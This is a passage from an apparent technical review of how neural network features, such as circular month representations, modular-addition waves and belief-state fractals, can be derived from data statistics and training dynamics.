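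Many of the strongest modes are easy to interpret. For both word2vec and its approximation, the first mode corresponds to names common in biographies, the second to government and the third to geography. By about the hundredth, the words closest to a mode have nothing obvious in common. More abstract concepts, such as the difference between "went" and "going", are spread over several strong modes. Weaker modes mostly add noise, so a concept's direction can get clearer during training and then blur again. One can also calculate this change from M.

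All this counts as a derivation because no constant comes from a trained network. But people had already been solving analogies with word vectors for over a decade, so the theory explains after the fact why such directions exist. Its new results are which modes form, how strong they are and the order in which they form.

### Why the months form a circle

In text, how often two months appear together depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year. January and February appear together about as often as November and December. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, call this translation symmetry, because moving both months forward by the same amount doesn't change how often they appear together. They proved that if a table of how often words appear together has this symmetry, its eigenmodes are sines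 and cosines.

Four seasons are enough to see how this makes a circle. Suppose that neighbouring seasons appear together 1.5 times as often as chance, which makes their entry in M 0.4, and that opposite seasons appear together exactly as often as chance. With 1 for each season paired with itself, the table is:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
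| Spring | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Summer | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Autumn | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |

Its eigenmodes and eigenvalues are

(1, 1, 1, 1) with λ = 1.8
(1, 0, −1, 0) with λ = 1
(0, 1, 0, −1) with λ = 1
(1, −1, 1, −1) with λ = 0.2.

For example, multiplying the winter row by (1, 0, −1, 0) gives 1 × 1 + 0 × (−1) = 1, and the summer row gives −1, so the table leaves this pattern unchanged. The mode with λ = 1.8 has the same value for every season, so subtracting the average vector removes it. The two modes with λ = 1 are a cosine and a sine, each sampled four times a year. Scaled to length 1, they put winter at (0.71, 0), spring at (0, 0.71), summer at (−0.71, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.71), so the seasons lie on a circle in calendar order. The weakest mode raises winter and summer by 0.22 and lowers spring and autumn by the same amount, which bends the circle slightly into a saddle shape.

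The shape is a circle rather than an ellipse because the eigenvalues are equal. They are equal because the calendar has no special starting point, so a wave that peaks in winter must be exactly as strong as one that peaks in spring.

With twelve months there are also waves that repeat two, three or more times a year. On Wikipedia, the entries of M shrink roughly exponentially with the gap Δ between two months, as e^(−Δ/σ). If we treat the year as having length 2, and there are many evenly spaced words, the wave that repeats n times a year forms a circle with a radius proportional to

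√(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)).

If σ is 0.5, or three months, the once-a-year circle is about 1.8 times as wide as the twice-a-year one. Slow waves are always the strongest, so the top two dimensions show a plain circle and the ripples appear only in later dimensions.

Historical years don't wrap around, since 2020 is not next to 1700. Their modes are still waves, but the waves don't have to complete a whole number of cycles over the range. The top two dimensions therefore trace an open loop.

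### How well the curves fit

Karkada and colleagues (2026) estimated the constants of the exponential from the text alone and used them to draw the predicted curves for months and years. They compared these curves with word vectors from 2.72 billion tokens of Wikipedia, and with the activity of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, on prompts such as "In the year 1776". The shapes matched well in both, and the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves were about right. The theory usually gets the overall scale wrong because it assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, while the real M has many.

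Some of the mismatches have simple causes. The word vector for "May" is out of place because "may" is also a verb, so the researchers left it out when they calculated the plane of the circle. Gemma's representations of years such as 1735 and 1835 are more alike than predicted because the model reads each digit as a separate token.

American states are unevenly spaced, so their eigenmodes have no simple formula, but a computer can find them from a table in which co-occurrence depends only on the distance between two states. The strongest eigenmodes vary slowly across the map, such as from one coast to the other, and both the word vectors and Gemma show similar patterns. For Gemma, the researchers first had to set aside the strongest mode, which mainly distinguished states with two-token names, such as New York.

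The word vectors match the theory, but the researchers calculated them from M instead of training them by gradient descent, so the comparison only tests whether Wikipedia has the symmetry that the theory assumes. The evidence that training would find the same modes comes from the 2025 paper. Gemma is a harder test because it is a transformer, and the theorems don't cover transformers. Gemma may match the theory because language models learn pairwise statistics before more complicated ones, as several studies cited by Karkada and colleagues (2026) found.

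Researchers had observed the circles, the ripples and the linear maps before this theory existed, so it explains them after the fact. But it also made two predictions that nobody had checked.

One prediction is that plotting any two modes against each other should give a Lissajous curve, the figure traced by a point that swings at one frequency horizontally and another vertically. For example, a wave plotted against another of twice its frequency can make a figure of eight. Word vectors for historical years followed the predicted curves, with kinks at the two world wars, because so many Wikipedia articles are about the war years that those years are not interchangeable with others.

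The other consequence is that a probe can read off the year more accurately when it has more waves to use, because it has to combine them to approximate a straight line. If the probe may use only the r strongest dimensions, its squared error should fall in proportion to r^(−1/D), where D is 1 for time and 2 for a map. Halving the error therefore takes twice as many dimensions for years and four times as many for places. Karkada and colleagues (2026) tested this on the years from 1900 to 2020 and found the predicted rate. Both tests used word vectors, so neither shows that the new predictions hold in a language model.

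### Why the circle survives without the months' co-occurrences

Karkada and colleagues (2026) tested whether the circle comes from how often months appear together. They set every entry of M for a pair of months to zero, as though months appeared together only by chance, and left the rest of the table for 25,000 words unchanged. They describe this as removing every sentence in which two months co-occur, but they edited the table rather than the text. With 1,000 numbers in each word's vector, the months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products of their vectors came close to the deleted entries.

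This happens because the use of many other words depends on the time of year. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" appears more often near "August". "December" and "January" therefore have similar rows in M, even if they never appear near each other, and these similar rows lead to similar vectors.

If N seasonal words are spread evenly round the year, they all contribute to the once-a-year wave, and the wave's eigenvalue grows in proportion to N. Removing the co-occurrences between months changes only 12 × 12 = 144 entries of the co-occurrence matrix, however large N is, so when N is large the change is too small to disturb the strongest modes.

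The circle depends on compression. If each word's vector had as many numbers as there are words in the vocabulary, the vectors could reproduce the zeros exactly and the circle would be lost. With fewer numbers, the model has to fill in the missing entries from the strong seasonal pattern. Adding just ten seasonal words to a table of the twelve months restored the circle, but adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not.

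One therefore can't reliably predict whether a feature will form by counting only the passages directly about it, and deleting those passages wouldn't reliably prevent the feature from forming.

### Chords and stars

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, October 2026) extends the theory from shifts along a line or around a circle to many other kinds of symmetry. It first derives the circle of months again, then turns to music.

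There are 24 major and minor triads, the basic three-note chords of Western harmony. If co-occurrence stays the same when all the chords are moved up by the same interval, or inverted so that major and minor swap, the theory predicts two interleaved circles, one for each kind of chord. In 371 chorales by Bach, this symmetry accounted for 82 per cent of the variation in M, using 19 separate numbers instead of the full table's 300. Along the two strongest dimensions, the predicted chord vectors had an average cosine of 0.98 with the real ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

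The resulting order is the circle of fifths from music theory. Other researchers had found it in chord vectors in 2021, so this derivation also came after the feature was found. ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences, has the same arrangement, with a cosine of 0.91. However, the prediction behind that figure used similarities measured inside ChordBERT, so it is not a forecast from the music.

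The stars are a better test of the theory. Earlier in 2026, Berdnikov and Liokumovich had found that several language models arrange 188 stars and constellations on a sphere. According to the theory, this should happen if co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two objects in the sky. There should also be finer patterns in other dimensions, called spherical harmonics, which are the equivalent of ripples on a circle. Storan and colleagues found these patterns, in the expected order, in five of the seven models whose activity Berdnikov and Liokumovich had published.

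In one of these models, Mistral Large 2, the sphere had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the true positions, compared with 0.12 when the objects were shuffled. The theory predicted the next finer pattern, which the people who found the sphere had not reported. Its cosine similarity was 0.73, compared with 0.17 when the objects were shuffled.

The sphere was harder to get from text. Vectors calculated from four astronomy books, totaling 131,000 tokens, had a cosine of 0.55 with the true positions, compared with 0.22 for shuffled objects. Some agreement was expected, because Storan and colleagues had picked these four from 24 books for having co-occurrences that tracked positions in the sky. Their simulations suggest that vectors from 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind would match the language model.

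A Wikipedia sample 130 times as large as the four books showed no such relationship, with a correlation of 0.01, because most of the words there had nothing to do with the sky. Anyone using that sample to predict a language model's features would have concluded that there would be no sphere. So predicting a feature requires knowing which part of the training text matters for it, as well as which statistic to compute.

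### What lies between two weekdays

The theory predicts where the seven weekdays should lie, but not whether the points between them mean anything. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* reported that phrases such as "very early on Monday" move the representation slightly towards Sunday, which suggests that the circle represents time continuously through the week.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found in *Spokes, not a Ring* that Llama 3.1 8B represents weekdays more like seven separate states than a continuous circle. When they moved the activity in an early layer around the circle at a constant speed, the model's output hardly changed near each weekday and changed quickly between weekdays. Neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, but mentioning a clock time shifted the representation by at most 6.3 degrees, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy"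 shifted it about as much. Moving the activity towards the next day also had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted for an event such as a train leaving.

This shows how little we can infer about behaviour from a feature's position, though it doesn't contradict the derivation, which is about the positions of words. Someone who had correctly predicted the circle from word counts might well have wrongly predicted that a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday would mean Monday night.

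### How often a fact must appear

Language models also represent facts, such as which instrument a musician plays. For some relations, a linear rule maps the subject to the answer. For example, multiplying the representation of "Miles Davis" by a matrix and adding a vector gives approximately the representation from which the model produces "trumpet", and the same matrix and vector work for other musicians. For other relations, no such rule works well.

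Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) asked whether word counts could predict which relations would have a linear rule in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. They studied 25 relations in three models whose training text is public. To score a rule, they used it to edit the representation of a subject and checked how often the model then gave another subject's answer, such as "guitar" instead of "trumpet" for Miles Davis. They also counted how often each subject and its answer appeared in the same stretch of training text.

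The score had a correlation of 0.82 with the average number of co-occurrences. The correlation with how often the subject appeared was only 0.66, and with the answer 0.59, so it matters that the two appear together. Above a certain average count, relations had scores of around 0.9 or more:

| Model | Average co-occurrences needed |
|---|---|
| OLMo, 7 billion weights | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion weights | about 2,000 |
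| OLMo, 1 billion weights | about 4,000 |

It did not matter when in training a relation reached the threshold. Merullo and colleagues tested eight checkpoints of the OLMo models, taken after between 41 billion and 2 trillion tokens, and found good linear rules even at the earliest one for relations that were already common enough. We can therefore use the threshold to estimate when a rule will form. If the two terms in a relation's pairs appear together 100 times on average in the first 41 billion tokens, and continue at that rate, the larger OLMo model should have a linear rule for the relation after about 410 billion tokens.

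This forecast relies on thresholds fitted to trained models, and no theory explains why they should be near 1,000 rather than 100. Three models are too few to establish how the threshold depends on model size. The evidence is also correlational, so common relations might be easier for some other reason. Some relations had good rules without reaching the threshold.

Facts need thousands of direct co-occurrences, while the months need none. This is likely because thousands of words carry information about the season, but few sentences reveal what Miles Davis played without naming both him and the trumpet.

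### Edge filters from natural images

Images also have a translation symmetry, because an object can appear anywhere in a photograph. The correlation between two pixels therefore depends mainly on the distance between them. As with the months, this makes the eigenmodes of a table of pixel correlations waves that extend across the whole image. But the first layers of trained image networks mostly contain small edge detectors, so the pairwise statistics that work so well for months predict the wrong features for images.

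Pairwise correlations between pixels record how strong each wave is but not how the waves line up. An edge is a place where waves of many frequencies line up, so detecting one requires statistics that involve more than two pixels at a time.

In 1996, Olshausen and Field found a way to get edges from natural scenes, called sparse coding. It describes each small patch of an image as a sum of patterns, each multiplied by some amount:

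patch ≈ a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + a₃φ₃ + …

The method adjusts the patterns φ to keep both the error in the description and a penalty on the amounts a small. The penalty favours descriptions in which most of the amounts are zero. Describing a patch that contains one edge takes many waves but only one or two edge-shaped patterns, so the method produces small, oriented, edge-like filters.

Biologists had already found cells with this kind of response in the visual cortex, and the 1996 result was meant to explain them. It would also have correctly predicted the first layer of AlexNet, which came 16 years later. But sparse coding is itself a learning procedure, and its objective is to describe images rather than classify them. It shows that edges are a good code for natural scenes, but it doesn't derive what a classifier will learn.

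In *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) trained a network with one hidden layer to tell apart two kinds of synthetic image, one of which varied more rapidly across space than the other. A single setting controlled how sharp the edges in the images were. Every hidden neuron was connected to every pixel, so nothing in the architecture favoured small filters, but about half of the 100 hidden neurons still ended up with large weights only in one small region of the image.

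They then repeated the training with blurry images that had the same pairwise correlations but were Gaussian, meaning that their average and pairwise correlations describe them completely. The neurons learned waves instead of localised filters. The two sets of images differed only in their higher-order statistics, so those statistics must produce the localised filters.

For a single neuron, Ingrosso and Goldt derived how this happens. With w for the neuron's weights, and leaving out some details, training follows

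dw/dt = a·Cw + b·T(w, w, w).

C holds the pairwise correlations. T holds the part of the four-pixel correlations that pairwise ones can't account for, and it is exactly zero for Gaussian images. The filter becomes localised when the equation includes T, but never without it, however sharp the edges are. The strongest pattern in T is a small bump, and as the researchers made the image features larger, the width of the filter closely followed the width of the bump. One can therefore calculate from the images alone that a small filter will form and roughly how wide it will be, but not where it will be, because every position is equally good.

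This explains why the theory of deep linear networks can't produce edge detectors, since training in those networks depends only on pairwise statistics. However, the derivation covers only one neuron and synthetic images, and it accounts for the filters' small size but not their tuning to edges at a particular angle. With many neurons, the weight vectors push each other apart, and no one has solved that case yet. According to the paper, fully connected networks trained to classify real images also don't develop such filters without special help. Practical image networks usually avoid the problem by using convolutional layers, whose filters are small from the start.

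### Where the approach stops

A table of word pairs leaves out most of what a sentence means. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contribute the same counts to M. The theory also gives each word a single vector, whereas a language model changes its representation of a word based on context. Karkada and colleagues (2026) observed this with "May". When the prompt made clear that it was a month, the arrangement of the months' representations became more circular from layer to layer, and the researchers say they have no theory of how this happens.

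Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, came closer to language models by using pairs of a context and its next word instead of pairs of words. Their table has a row for every word and a column for every context, with a 1 if the word ever follows that context in the training text and a 0 otherwise. After subtracting each column's average, they took the singular value decomposition, as in the analysis of deep linear networks. In a small dataset of sentences about organisms, the strongest mode separated animals from plants, and weaker ones separated mammals from other animals. They showed that a simplified model trained with a squared-error loss learns the stronger modes faster.

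But this result depends on the assumption that the network can give each context any representation, which ignores the architecture. This may matter little for short contexts. A passage of a thousand words, however, will almost never occur twice, so its column contains a single 1, for the word that followed it. Two such passages then look identical if the same word follows them and unrelated if different words do, whatever they are about. How a network recognises that two new passages are similar depends on its layers, which the assumption leaves out.

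Some features don't correspond to particular words. An induction head can complete a pair of tokens that never appeared together in training if the pair appeared earlier in the same text. No entry in a co-occurrence table represents this kind of copying. Similarly, researchers have found curve detectors in the deeper layers of image networks, but nobody has calculated them from image statistics.

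Statistics of three or more words at a time could be used in principle, but most combinations would never occur even in a very large text. A vocabulary of 25,000 words has 625 million ordered pairs and more than 15 trillion ordered triples. Theorists could avoid this problem for months and stars because they knew which words belonged together and which symmetry to look for. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has found a simple description of this kind for natural data in general.

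## Small networks trained on tasks with a known structure

With natural data, a theorist has to guess which statistics matter. In a toy task, the experimenter writes the rule that produces the data, so a failed prediction can't be blamed on an unknown statistic. One such task is to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, and the experimenter knows the answer to every one. The networks are also small enough to train hundreds of times and to analyze completely.

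### How a small transformer adds

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of these sums. It memorised them within about 1,400 passes through the training set, but it kept failing on the other sums until around the 10,000th pass, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

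The researchers then worked out the network's method from its weights and activations. It places each number a on a circle, at the point with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k is the frequency, or how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wrap around the circle. Two identities from school trigonometry then give the position of the sum:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
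sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

Finally, the network gives each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc),

which is highest when c is the right answer.

An ordinary clock makes the numbers easier, with 12 in place of 113 and k = 1, so that each hour is 30 degrees. To add 8 and 6, we place them at 240 and 180 degrees:

cos 240° = −0.5, sin 240° = −0.87
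cos 180° = −1, sin 180° = 0.

The first identity gives (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5, and the second gives (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87. The point (0.5, 0.87) lies at 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock, which is correct because 14 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 12. The answer 2 scores 1, the answer 3 scores 0.87, and the answer 8, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

With 113 numbers, one circle is not enough, because some wrong answers score almost as well as the right one, which scores 1. At frequency k = 14, an answer that is too high by 8 scores 0.998. At k = 35, the same answer scores −0.990. Adding the two scores therefore gives 2 for the right answer and only 0.008 for the wrong one. The network used five frequencies in this way. Removing any one of them from its output increased the loss sharply, while removing everything except these five cut the loss by 70 per cent.

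Nanda and colleagues also trained the network from four other random seeds. It learned the same method each time, but with different frequencies:

| Run | Frequencies used |
|---|---|
| Main run | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

The task doesn't favor any frequency. Because 113 is prime, we can multiply every number by, say, 5, keep the remainder after dividing by 113, and get the same addition table with the numbers relabelled. This relabelling turns frequency 1 into frequency 5, and other multipliers turn it into each of the other frequencies. So all 56 distinct frequencies are equally likely to appear, and no theory could predict which ones a run will use without knowing its seed.

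### Deriving the waves

Nobody had predicted the circles. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) call the finding unexpected in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, and try to explain why a network would learn this method when many others would also give the right answers.

Their explanation uses the margin, which is the score of the right answer minus the score of the best wrong one, taken on the question where this gap is smallest. Scaling up all the weights together increases the margin without changing any answer, so a fair comparison requires networks whose weights have the same total size. According to an earlier theorem, the networks with the lowest loss under a very small penalty on large weights are the ones with the largest margin. One can therefore look for the largest margin directly, without following the training.

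Morwani and colleagues studied addition modulo a prime p in networks with one hidden layer whose neurons square their input. They proved that, with at least 4(p − 1) neurons and a particular measure of weight size, in every network with the largest margin each neuron's weights are waves of a single frequency, and every frequency appears in at least one neuron.

A simplified version of the argument shows why neurons specialise in one frequency. A neuron has three lists of weights, for the first number, the second number and the output. Each frequency adds the product of its strengths in the three lists to the average margin, but the sum of all the squared strengths is limited. If the limit is 1 and the neuron uses only one frequency, each strength is 1/√3 and the product is 0.19. If it uses two frequencies equally, each strength is 1/√6 and the two products add up to only 0.14.

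In experiments, networks that met the theorem's conditions came close to the largest possible margin, and almost every neuron had a single frequency. With ReLU neurons and the usual penalty, which the theorem doesn't cover, the strongest frequency made up about 90 per cent of a typical neuron's weights by squared strength. Nanda and colleagues had already found single frequencies, so the derivation explains them after the fact. The prediction that every frequency would be present was new, and it was correct for these networks. It would have been wrong for the transformer, which used between three and five of its 56 frequencies.

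A largest-margin argument predicts the end point of training but not the path to it. *Alternating Gradient Flows* derives the path for networks with one hidden layer that start from very small weights. At first all the neurons are dormant, meaning their outputs are too small to affect the error. Each neuron's weights turn towards the pattern that best matches the error, then grow. When the first neurons reach a normal size, they remove part of the error. The remaining neurons turn towards what is left, and the cycle repeats. The loss therefore falls in steps, and the network learns one new feature at each step.

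To get a definite order for modular addition, the paper presents the numbers in a more general way. The experimenter chooses a list of p values, called a template, and represents the number a by shifting the template a places. Any template is a sum of waves. According to the derivation, the network learns the frequencies of these waves in order of strength, strongest first. The paper tested this with p = 20 and a template made of three waves, with frequencies 1, 3 and 5 and strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned them in that order, and the theory's curve closely followed the network's. The minimum wait for the next frequency is inversely proportional to the cube of its strength, so, other things being equal, halving a wave's strength makes the minimum wait eight times as long.

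This is a full derivation of which features form and when, but it applies only when the template's waves differ in strength. In the standard version of the task, the template is a single 1 followed by zeros, and all its waves are equally strong, so the theory predicts a tie among them.

### What the seed decides

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, worked out how the starting weights determine which frequency each neuron learns. A neuron's random starting weights contain a little of every frequency. The frequency that starts strongest, and whose waves in the two layers are best aligned, grows exponentially faster than the others until it is the only one left. The starting weights therefore show which frequency has the advantage in each neuron before training begins.

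Without the seed, one can still predict how the frequencies will be distributed across neurons. In follow-up work described below, the same researchers proved that each neuron is equally likely to end up with any of the frequencies. The 2026 experiments with p = 23 had 512 neurons and 11 frequencies. If the neurons' outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one frequency is missing is less than one in 10²⁰, and all 11 appeared.

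The proofs depend on the details of training. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that training a one-neuron network on this task can produce weights that combine waves of several frequencies instead of just one. None of these derivations explains why the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, which had attention and learned from only some of the sums, used so few frequencies.

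The moment of grokking is also hard to predict. Nanda and colleagues tracked how well the network would do if it kept only its five frequencies, and found that this improved long before its accuracy on new sums did. The method had been forming gradually while the network still appeared to be memorising. But they could identify those frequencies only from the finished network. Barez and colleagues note that this is typical of such measures, and Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they could not predict the timing. All five of their runs finished memorising at about the same point, yet grokked at different times.

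However, a theory of why grokking happens has led to correct predictions. In 2023, Varma and co-workers proposed that the memorised answers and the general method compete, and that the penalty on large weights favours whichever gets the same result with smaller weights. Memorising more examples takes larger weights, so the penalty should favour memorising when there are few examples. They predicted that a network that had grokked would go back to memorising if they continued training it on a small enough part of the data. Barez and colleagues report that experiments confirmed this.

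### Clocks and pizzas

Networks that represent numbers on a circle can still add them in different ways. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, compared two transformers that both learned to add perfectly, this time with p = 59. One had ordinary attention, which sets how much information a transformer takes from each token, depending on what the tokens are. The other had constant attention, so it always took the same amount from both numbers.

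Both networks put the numbers on circles. The trigonometric method, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock, has to multiply cos(wa) by cos(wb), and attention can do that. With constant attention, the network can only average the two points before passing the result to its ReLU neurons. The average is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

It lies inside the circle, on a line whose angle depends only on the sum. The network can thus find the answer by working out which slice of the disc the point is in, which is why this method is called the pizza. Its score for the answer c is

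|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are.

On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 6 and 10 + 4 both come to 2. The clock method gives the answer 2 a score of 1 in both cases. The pizza method gives it 0.87 for 8 + 6 but 0 for 10 + 4, because 10 and 4 are on opposite sides of the circle and their average is at the centre, where all the slices meet. A pizza network needs several circles so that pairs scoring low on one can score higher on another. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the constant-attention network to one circle, it got 32.8 per cent of sums right, compared with 91.4 per cent with three. The pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in the scores from a single circle, while the clock formula accounted for 75 per cent.

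To find out what determines which method a network learns, the researchers trained many networks that mixed the two designs, with attention rates ranging from 0 (constant attention) to 1 (ordinary attention). Networks learned the pizza method at low rates and the clock method at high rates, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. The boundary moved to higher rates in wider networks, perhaps because extra width helps the ReLU neurons more than it helps attention. So one can predict the method from the attention rate and the width, but only by using a boundary fitted to networks already trained.

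Many networks used neither method. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that learned the task passed the researchers' strict test for arranging the numbers in circles, as did 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along lines or in more complicated curves, which the paper leaves mostly unexplained.

For their pizza explanation, Zhong and colleagues tried every input to establish what the ReLU layer does, but they didn't explain how it does it. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains that the layer performs numerical integration. Each neuron contributes the area of one thin strip under a curve, and together the strips approximate the total area.

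Later researchers have questioned whether clocks and pizzas are really different. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both as an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, if we know a number's remainders after division by 3 and by 4, we know its remainder after division by 12. Since 59 is prime, it has no smaller factors to use like 3 and 4, but a wave can serve as a rough substitute. For example, neurons with frequency 15 respond to numbers about four apart, because 59/15 is about 3.93. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a set of evenly spaced numbers, and several frequencies together leave only one.

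Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, went further and argued that the clock does not occur in practice. They grouped neurons by frequency and examined the shape of each group's activity before the ReLU function. Networks with ordinary and with constant attention both produced the flat disc of the pizza, as did the two trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In each case, two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation. The exception was a design without attention that places the two numbers' vectors end to end instead of adding them. Its neurons' activity formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which takes four dimensions. One could have guessed both shapes from the architecture, since adding two points on a circle fills a disc and keeping them separate gives a torus.

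I think the disagreement is partly about the level of description.

The two trained networks differ measurably, for example in how symmetrically their scores respond to the two inputs, but they can still share a shape at one layer and a broad overall strategy. Someone predicting "the algorithm" would have to specify in advance which of these they meant.

### Multiplying permutations

Addition on a clock forms a group, a set of operations that one can combine and undo. Another group is S₅, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. In S₅ the order of operations matters, because swapping the first and second objects and then the second and third gives a different arrangement from making those swaps in the reverse order.

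*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the clock method to general groups. Just as a rotation can be written as a 2×2 matrix, the elements of any finite group can be written as matrices that multiply in the same way as the elements combine. The basic sets of such matrices are called irreducible representations, or irreps ("representation" here does not refer to neural activity). According to the paper, a trained network turns a and b into matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and gives each answer c a score equal to the sum of the diagonal entries of ρ(abc⁻¹). This score is largest when c = ab. For rotations it is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), the same score as in the clock method.

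In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered networks trained on S₅ and S₆ and found a different algorithm. In their account, the networks use subgroups (smaller groups inside the full one) and cosets (the equal-sized blocks into which a subgroup divides the group). For example, the rearrangements that move the first object to third place form a coset. If one rearrangement moves the first object to third place, and the next moves whatever is in third place to fourth, then together they move the first object to fourth place. Enough facts of this kind determine the answer, so the network doesn't need to multiply matrices.

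The two accounts are hard to tell apart because they predict similar weights. A list that records where each rearrangement sends the first object is, apart from a constant, made up of entries from a single irrep of S₅, so researchers looking for either irreps or cosets will find them in the same weights. In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and co-workers gave a more complete description that draws on both accounts, and tested it by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network. For S₅, they proved an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 per cent of the networks they trained. The test is demanding, but the description did not fully account for the other 55 per cent of the networks.

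The derivations cover what the two sides agree on. Morwani and colleagues proved that, for S₅ and some other groups, every neuron in a largest-margin network uses a single irrep, and every irrep except the trivial one appears. For other groups, only some irreps appear. He, Wang and colleagues analysed training itself in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026). They proved that, for any finite group and almost any starting weights, each neuron in their set-up settles on one irrep (together with its mirror image, where it has one). One can therefore calculate the possible features from the group alone.

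In both disputes, the researchers knew the task exactly and could inspect every weight, but they disagreed about the algorithm. Knowing the task considerably narrows down which features a network might learn, but it doesn't necessarily determine how the network combines them.

### Beliefs about a hidden state

The networks above learned a fixed rule. A language model predicts the next token, and to do this well it has to keep track of things the text doesn't state. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai and co-workers calculated what an ideal predictor would keep track of, then looked for it in trained transformers.

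The training data came from hidden Markov processes. Such a process moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each step, and the predictor receives only the tokens. Suppose a process has three states, each matched to one of the letters A, B and C. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the letter that matches its state with probability 0.85 and each of the other letters with probability 0.075.

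An ideal predictor holds a belief, which is a list of probabilities b₁, b₂ and b₃ for the three states. After each token it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

new bⱼ ∝ P(token | state j) × Σᵢ bᵢ P(i → j).

If the belief starts at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), seeing an A changes it to (0.85, 0.075, 0.075), and then seeing a B changes it to (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). The opposite order would give (0.59, 0.36, 0.05), because the more recent letter counts for more.

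The three probabilities add up to 1, so we can plot every belief as a point in a triangle with one corner for each state. Seeing an A moves all the points in the triangle into a smaller, distorted copy near the first corner, and B and C do the same near the other two. After two letters there are nine still smaller copies, after three there are 27, and so on. The beliefs that can occur therefore form a fractal, which we can calculate from the process before training any network.

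Shai and co-workers trained a transformer on the output of a process of this kind, then used linear regression, a simple kind of probe, to map the network's activity to the calculated beliefs. The mapped points reproduced the fractal, including much of its fine detail. They also applied the same method at earlier stages of training. The pattern was absent at the start and sharpened as training went on, so regression would not find it in just any network.

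This first process is a fairly easy test, because the next-token probabilities alone determine the belief. Any network that predicts the next token well must contain that information, though not necessarily in this shape. The researchers therefore also used a process that repeatedly generates two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. Here, different beliefs about the position in the cycle can lead to the same prediction for the next bit. The last layer, which only has to produce that prediction, lost some of the differences between beliefs. But the researchers recovered the predicted geometry from the combined activity of all the layers, and it matched that activity much better than the next-token probabilities did.

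This is probably the best example from toy tasks of a prediction made before anyone had seen the feature. But the evidence comes from a probe, so it doesn't establish that the network uses these beliefs. The prediction also comes from the data alone, so it covers what the network should represent but not how a particular architecture will compute it.

*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski et al., 2025) addresses the second problem. An ideal predictor updates its belief one token at a time, but an attention layer processes all the earlier tokens at once, so it can't carry out the exact updates. Piotrowski and co-workers changed the equations to account for this limit. The new equations predicted the distorted shapes after the first attention layer, as well as how much attention each token gets. The early layers therefore depart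 from the ideal geometry, which is set by the data, in a way that the architecture explains.

Another difficulty is the size of the belief a network may have to represent. If a text depends on five independent processes with three states each, there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations of states. A single belief about all the combinations takes 242 numbers, while a separate belief about each process takes two, or ten in total. *Transformers Learn Factored Representations* (Shai and co-workers, 2026) derived the geometry of both the single belief and the separate ones, and found that transformers learn the separate beliefs, each in its own set of dimensions. Early in training they did so even when the processes were not quite independent and separate beliefs made the predictions slightly worse. This result makes it more plausible that large models have similar geometry, but nobody can calculate that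 geometry for ordinary text without knowing the process that generates the text.

### Storing more features than there are neurons

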